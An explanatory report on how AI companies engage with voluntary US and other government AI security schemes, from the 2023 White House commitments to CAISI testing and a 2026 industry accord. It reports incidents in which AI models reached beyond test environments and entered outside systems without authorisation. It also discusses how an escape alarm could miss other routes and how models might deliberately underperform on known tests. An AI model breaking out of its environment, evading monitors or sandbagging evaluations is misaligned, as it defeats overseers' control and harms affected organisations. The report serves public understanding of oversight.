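# How AI companies engage with voluntary government AI security standards

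## What are voluntary government AI security standards?

Voluntary government AI security standards are rules that a government asks AI developers to follow but that no law requires them to accept. They mostly cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. These models can write software and answer questions in most fields, and the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon. A company that joins may promise to test a model for these dangers before releasing it, protect it from theft, let a government laboratory examine it, or hire an outside auditor. In this report, "voluntary scheme" means any standard, pledge, code or testing arrangement of this sort.

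Governments have had different reasons for choosing voluntary standards over binding rules. President Joe Biden's administration, which secured the first large pledge in July 2023, treated voluntary commitments as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), gave the practical reason that binding rules would take time to get through the legislative process. President Donald Trump's administration has made light regulation a policy in its own right. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributed the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with burdensome rules.

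Most of the record concerns eight companies. OpenAI develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic develops Claude. Google develops its Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Microsoft, the software and cloud-computing company, offers its own models alongside OpenAI's. Meta, which owns Facebook, has let anyone download the weights of many of its models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Amazon rents out computing power and also develops models, while Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, makes the chatbot Grok. Sources from 2026 also call it SpaceXAI or SpaceX. For example, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* places xAI at a White House meeting where other reports place SpaceX.

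The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical guidance. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business conduct. Britain has its own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

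### Four kinds of scheme

In a public pledge, companies announce a list of promises jointly with a government. The leading example is the set of eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The companies carry out the promises, and the government's role can end with the announcement. The main pressure on a company to keep its promises is the embarrassment of being seen to break them, and that works only if outsiders can find out.

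A testing agreement is made between one developer and one public body, and it lets officials examine the developer's models. The US AI Safety Institute announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and planned to suggest ways to make them safer. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities and try its safeguards while the developer can still change them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered similar agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements let government scientists examine models themselves, on terms the company has accepted, instead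 of depending on the company's own account as they would under a pledge.

Companies can follow technical guidance without signing anything. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released on 26 January 2023 after public drafts and workshops. Congress required NIST to write the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but did not require companies to use it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 describes the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, including reliability, safety, security, transparency and privacy. Part 2 divides an organisation's risk management work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

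If a developer's new model writes code well enough that it might also write malware, its staff map the risk by working out who will use the model and what a criminal could do with it. They measure the risk by testing how much useful malware the model produces, and manage it by deciding whether to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. Governing applies at every step and includes deciding who has the authority to stop a release.

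The framework does not set a passing score. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and acknowledges that organisations will have to trade some qualities off against others. Two companies can therefore follow the framework faithfully, find the same level of risk, and make opposite decisions about release.

The text is also changing. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a supplement on generative AI from July 2024, a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026, and a revision that is under way. The revision is partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" therefore means little without a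 date to show which version it refers to.

A code tied to a law differs from other voluntary standards because a company that refuses the code still has to obey the law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out ways for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also says in its published answers on the code that the code creates no obligations of its own. The obligations come from the Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

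### What "security" covers

The word "security" in these schemes refers to three different jobs, and a company can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

One aim of these standards is to prevent the theft of model weights. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or shut it down. The thief might be a foreign intelligence service or an employee, so protecting the weights requires both ordinary cybersecurity and controls on staff.

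Another aim of these standards is to defend working AI systems against attack. NIST calls a system secure if it can keep its information confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err), data poisoning (planting corrupt material in the training data), and extracting a model or its data through the connection that customers use.

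Misuse is also a security risk, although it involves no break-in. For example, a customer might ask a model for help creating a computer virus or a biological one. The security questions are how much help the model can give and whether its safeguards hold when the customer tries to get around them.

"Safety" is a broader term than "security". NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A medical system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is unsafe even if no one attacked or misused it. In politics, the term has also come to cover bias and discrimination.

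The distinction between AI "safety" and AI "security" has shifted since 2023. The Biden White House put tests for biological and cyber dangers under "Safety", and used "Security" for protecting model weights and finding vulnerabilities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, and left out bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in a written statement published by the UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

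In June 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention developers losing control of their models. Much of what a company called safety testing in 2023 would now count as security testing, even if the tests themselves had not changed.

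### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first round of promises to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the promises as non-binding. On 12 September, the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI is not among the sixteen companies.

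Each company promised to:

1. Test its models by "red-teaming", which means having staff and outside experts attack a model to find its faults. The subjects include biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical equipment, self-replication, and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards.
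3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights, by limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or records of origin so that users can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what its models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
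7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop frontier AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Only the third and fourth promises appear under the heading "Security" in the White House text. The third covers unreleased model weights, so a company that deliberately publishes a model's weights, as Meta has often done, does not break it. The wording is loose throughout. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators to assess companies.

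Five of the eight promises (red-teaming, protecting weights, offering bounties, watermarking and public reporting) apply only to models "within scope", and the White House changed the scope between the first two rounds. In July 2023, it covered models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which the text marked with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covered models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company had produced.

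The change mattered most for companies behind the leaders. If one of them had released its best model yet in late 2023, and that model was still weaker than GPT-4, the September wording would have called for red-teaming and a public report, while the July wording would have called for neither. Without the change, several of the eight newcomers would have signed promises that might never have applied to any of their models.

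But the new wording has its own gap. The July version compared a model with those already released, while the September version compares it with those the company has "produced". Under a literal reading, a developer could keep its strongest model in-house and release a weaker one that falls outside the scope, even if the weaker model beats every rival on the market. Neither version covers small or cheap models that set no record. The White House also did not specify in the September text whether the first seven companies had accepted the new scope.

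Officials softened the September text in smaller ways too. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and a company's contracts, and testers needed to look at the listed dangers only "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use.

Both versions contain the same clause on duration, under which the companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments have no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawing. Wang and colleagues point out that rescinding Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them. The clause names no country, so it is unclear whether a European or state law could end the commitments.

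### What "voluntary" means in law

A company has no duty to join a voluntary scheme, and the scheme itself has no penalty for joining and then doing less than promised. Wang and colleagues write that a company can therefore stay away, join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify. They also see advantages in letting companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

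Voluntary standards usually give governments no right to inspect companies. When companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, it created no mechanism for monitoring whether they kept them. Testing agreements give officials access to models, but only with the company's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 as memoranda of understanding, which normally record intentions and are not enforceable contracts. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government early access to certain models, but it bars officials from interpreting its provisions on frontier models as authority to require a licence.

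A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still be liable under American law. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC can enforce the 2023 commitments under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, conduct is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products are not exempt.

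The argument is stronger for some promises than for others. A customer might well choose an image generator because its maker promised to mark the output. It is harder to claim that customers relied on a promise to exchange threat reports with rival companies, and even harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to "work toward" something.

### Schemes from July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven companies make the eight commitments to the White House.
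- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join, under the revised scope.
- Autumn 2023: Canada and the G7 group of large economies each issue a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI.
- May 2024: companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
- 26 July 2024: Apple joins the White House commitments. NIST publishes its generative AI supplement on the same day.
- 29 August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
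- 10 July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among its voluntary standards.
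- 3 December 2026: the White House publishes deadlines for the same six companies, which agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported, the auditors have no date by which they must finish.

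## How does voluntary government testing in the US work, and who has joined?

The US government examines frontier models before release through two voluntary arrangements. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, has made separate agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since August 2024. The June 2026 order added a framework led by national security agencies and focused mainly on models' hacking ability. It is harder to tell which companies have joined this framework, because the White House has not published its text or any agreements made under it.

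### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to work with them on research into how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute's British counterpart was to help prepare feedback for the two companies. NIST tied the work to two Biden policies from 2023, the executive order on AI and the voluntary commitments by AI companies.

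Biden left office less than five months later. Axios recalled in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the institute had looked likely to turn from safety towards speeding up AI development under Trump. But the institute kept testing, and it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated the two agreements to match the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions. NIST did not list the terms that changed. Because Lutnick had told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", the agreements probably cover a narrower range of subjects, at least on paper.

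Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, while the White House was rethinking its dislike of safety testing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, had helped to prompt the change. The week before, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the security problems such models raise. Officials were also considering a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

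### What a test involves

For a CAISI evaluation, developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST.

They do this because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a tester asks a commercial chatbot to write code that would break into a hospital's network, it will probably refuse, and the refusal doesn't show whether the code would have worked. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure how much the model could help someone who had stolen its weights or found a way around its refusals. Tests on the finished product measure how hard the safeguards are to get around.

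Meta used the same method in its own tests of Muse Spark 1.1, which it released in July 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), staff tested the model alone, the model with the safeguards customers would encounter, and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards might contribute substantially to a chemical, biological or cyber catastrophe. It rated the risk remaining with safeguards as "moderate or lower" and released the model. An outside tester who saw only the finished product might have missed what Meta found without the safeguards.

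Meta's scores also show how quickly a government's test of one model can become a poor guide to the next. The original Muse Spark, launched in April, solved 65.4% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Muse Spark 1.1, launched three months later, solved 92.9%.

CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not give an example, but this could help testers judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct, since governments keep some of that information secret. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

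Developers decide how to respond to the test results. NIST describes any resulting improvements as voluntary, and in its announcement it mentions no passing score or power to delay a release. A company could learn from CAISI that its safeguards are weak and still launch the model on schedule without breaking any term NIST has made public.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total may cover assessments after release and other research as well as tests before release, because NIST gave it after a sentence describing all three. NIST did not break the figure down by company or type, so outsiders cannot use it to work out what share of the frontier models released since 2024 CAISI had examined before release.

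### How the June 2026 order works

Trump first planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, but he called the event off because he disliked the text. PBS quoted him as not wanting to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China and everyone else. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), reports that technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the signing. Trump signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony.

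The abandoned draft was no stricter on the central legal question. Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and found that both made the framework voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Neither text would have permitted the "FDA for AI" that some officials had talked of before the draft appeared. The name refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

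Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up the framework. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA defends civilian government networks. NIST has a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary, but the order does not name CAISI.

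The process that the White House laid down has several steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
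3. If the model qualifies, the developer can open it to officials as early as 30 days ahead of its planned release "to other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

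In the first step, the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly where the threshold lies. The definition is also narrow, since a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, even if it could provide dangerous information about viruses. CAISI could still test that model if its developer had signed an agreement, because CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more generally.

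The last step gives defenders a few weeks' head start on attackers who could use the same model. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals run. If everyone gets it on the same day, a criminal can start looking for flaws at once, while a hospital has to find them, wait for a repair and install it. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse, run voluntarily with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

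### When the 30 days run

The order sets the 30-day period before release to other trusted partners, which can come much earlier than public release. Many reports describe it as a period before public release, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes the period correctly.

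The difference could be months. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the order allows government access to begin on 1 September, before any outside organisation has the model. Under the common misreading, access would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks and power companies had started using the model. The word "other" in the order also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

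The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. PBS suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry. The order does not cover developers that release a model to the public without going to trusted partners first. According to Tech Policy Press, the government's dealings with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 also showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. A developer could not use the order in court to hold officials to the limit, because Trump included the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

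The clause in Section 3 that rules out compulsory licensing gives companies limited protection, because it restricts only that section and the order leaves intact all the powers agencies already have under other laws. In the same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily, Forlini reported.

### What is known of the unpublished framework

The order is public, but the framework officials wrote under it is not. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August 2026. Their accounts differ from the order in places.

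Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The order is not limited to closed-source models and refers only to cyber capabilities. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The NSA may be able to use the classified threshold to decide which models qualify, but a company that is unsure about its next model would have to ask.

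The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and its terms may not be interpreted to restrict these models after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would have had little influence on Chinese companies anyway. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open models, who told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

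During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some or all access to the model while officials examined it. If so, joining could be a considerable burden, because AI companies use their unreleased models in their own work. The restriction would also cover this internal use, which most proposals for AI rules have missed. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, and we can't tell which is meant without the text.

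Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, whereas an early version might be weaker or have different safeguards. But the developer has little time left to fix a serious problem and may have already announced a launch date.

Various officials will carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This fits poorly with Lutnick's decision to make CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement with CAISI and can also go to the NSA separately under the order. It is unclear whether one test could satisfy both.

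### What the companies have said and done

Microsoft announced agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It argued that companies cannot test for national security risks alone because they lack expertise that governments have. Its staff will work with NIST on adversarial testing, which means deliberately looking for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. The British agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, along with research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

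The point about expertise is a good one, because Microsoft knows its own products but has no intelligence service to tell it which attacks a hostile state is preparing. In the post, Microsoft promised to apply what it learned to its products and to share lessons from the work, but it did not commit to holding back a model that did badly in testing or to publishing the results for any particular model.

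OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which did not report what they asked for. The three companies were also working with officials on new models before the framework was finished. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

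Meta had still not agreed to voluntary testing on 23 June 2026, when Reuters, relaying a New York Times report, said that the administration was pressing the company by email to submit its models for review. Officials wanted Meta to join the five companies that had agreed to give CAISI advance access (Quartz, 2026). Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, replied that the company shared the administration's goals and was working through the details. "We hope to sign the agreement soon," the company said (Hale, 2026).

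It is still unclear whether Meta signed the CAISI agreement that officials had asked for in June. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July after giving a small group of outside users early access, but did not name them in its account of how it reached the decision. It then attended the White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan wrote that the companies there agreed to the proposed framework, and The Morning Dispatch later listed Meta among those taking part. However, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the companies agreed informally. Even if Meta accepted the framework, that would not mean it had signed the CAISI agreement.

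Whether Meta is the only major company without an agreement also depends on which companies count as major. Quartz's list of companies with agreements did not include Amazon or Nvidia.

| Company | CAISI agreement | Reported at the 4 August 2026 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
| Google | 5 May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
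| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 | Not named |
| Meta | None by late June 2026; later position unclear | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not in Quartz's June 2026 list | Yes |
| Amazon | Not in Quartz's June 2026 list | Not named |

Reports of the meeting also referred to other companies without naming them, so xAI and Amazon may have been there.

### Why the framework is secret

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results. Forlini was less sure that the work was finished, and described the companies at the 4 August meeting as reviewing a current draft.

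The White House had no plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Accounts differ on how many companies that meant. The official spoke of "many more" than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Forlini's sources said various smaller companies were at the meeting. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself, which fed a suspicion among smaller developers that the largest firms were writing the rules.

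Trump's order required the benchmarks and the threshold to be kept secret, but did not classify the framework or require its publication. The official conceded this to Axios, but said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

It is reasonable to keep the tests secret. A developer that saw the questions in advance could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them, and a list of the attacks the NSA fears most would help an attacker. There is much less reason to keep the rest of the framework secret, because an attacker would gain little from knowing when the 30 days begin, who can extend them, or how a small company applies.

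Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, feared overregulation instead and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work openly. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch that the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were any good.

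CAISI may also have stopped publishing its own results. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported on 10 June 2026 that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, though the tests would continue and the results would go to other parts of the government. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributed the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both accounts are second-hand, so the claim is less certain than the reports about the framework. If it is true, the public can no longer expect reports like the one on DeepSeek, and will learn how an American model did only if its developer or a leaker reveals it.

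On 10 September 2026, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December either.

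## What did six companies promise in the 2026 White House accord?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to control the dangers of their own frontier models and to have other people check the controls. President Trump signed the accord alongside the companies' executives and posted it that day on Truth Social, his social media site. The accord has no legal force. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to a set of them at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

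Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but here it just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

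### The four commitments

The text fills one page, and the signatures take up another. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then agree that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

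1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The risks listed are "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
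3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose a company installs an internal control, such as an alarm meant to alert staff when a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team might test the alarm by staging an escape attempt, and the outside auditor might repeat the test or review the records. If the alarm failed, the directors would hear about it from people other than the engineers who built it.

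The weak point is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. If the engineers designed the alarm to catch only one kind of connection, and it always did, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked even if the model got out by another route. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) says the auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That would be much harder than assessing the controls, which is the job described in the accord's text.

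The promise about hacking goes further than anything the companies accepted in 2023, when they agreed to test models for cyber capabilities and self-replication but did not promise to stop a model from breaking into other people's systems by itself. By September 2026, such break-ins were a practical problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

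Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff is a sensible response to that kind of failure if its directors are willing to overrule management.

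In other ways the accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments. Its four layers don't cover watermarks, bias or protecting model weights from theft, and they omit the earlier promise to publish reports on what models can do. The accord does provide for more checking. The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 promises, whereas three of the four layers exist to find out whether the company's controls work and to get them fixed. But the reports on these checks go to the company's own directors, so outsiders may learn little from them.

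Open models pose another problem, because Meta could hardly monitor a model "during deployment" once other people were running it on their own computers. The four layers include no exception for open models and no guidance for their developers.

### Who wrote it

The first draft came from one of the companies. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* for the news site Semafor, that the idea grew out of a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The week before the signing, Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping.

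*Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) combines accounts from Semafor and Politico. It reports that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then discussed what principles the industry's leaders could take to their White House lunch with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft beforehand, and Huang helped win over the other guests.

The reporting relies on several anonymous sources. Semafor had one source, whose account two others confirmed. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

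If the story is right, the accord went from a dinner conversation to the president's signature in about a week. NIST put its AI Risk Management Framework through public drafts and workshops. The hurry may explain why the accord is so short. A company that drafts an accord can also leave out the terms it least wants to accept. In late June, Meta had still not agreed to let CAISI test its models. Three months later, its chief executive drafted an accord that does not require any company to give government testers access. The reports do not show whether Meta's position on testing influenced Zuckerberg's draft.

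### Who signed and who did not

Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so the White House listed SpaceX when it published the deadlines in December.

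Unlike the other five signatories, Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that train models. Its signature matters more as a sign that the industry's main supplier supports the accord than for what its own models might do. The December deadlines also apply to Nvidia.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their earlier positions do not explain why. Microsoft had accepted CAISI testing in May. Amazon had called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards less than two weeks before the lunch, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

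A customer cannot assume that a company in one American scheme belongs to the others. Nvidia, for example, signed the accord but was not on the list of companies with CAISI agreements in June.

### How the signatories and Trump described it

Zuckerberg presented the accord as a minimum that the whole industry could accept. He told reporters outside the White House that "this is a start" and that companies might do more later. He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine.

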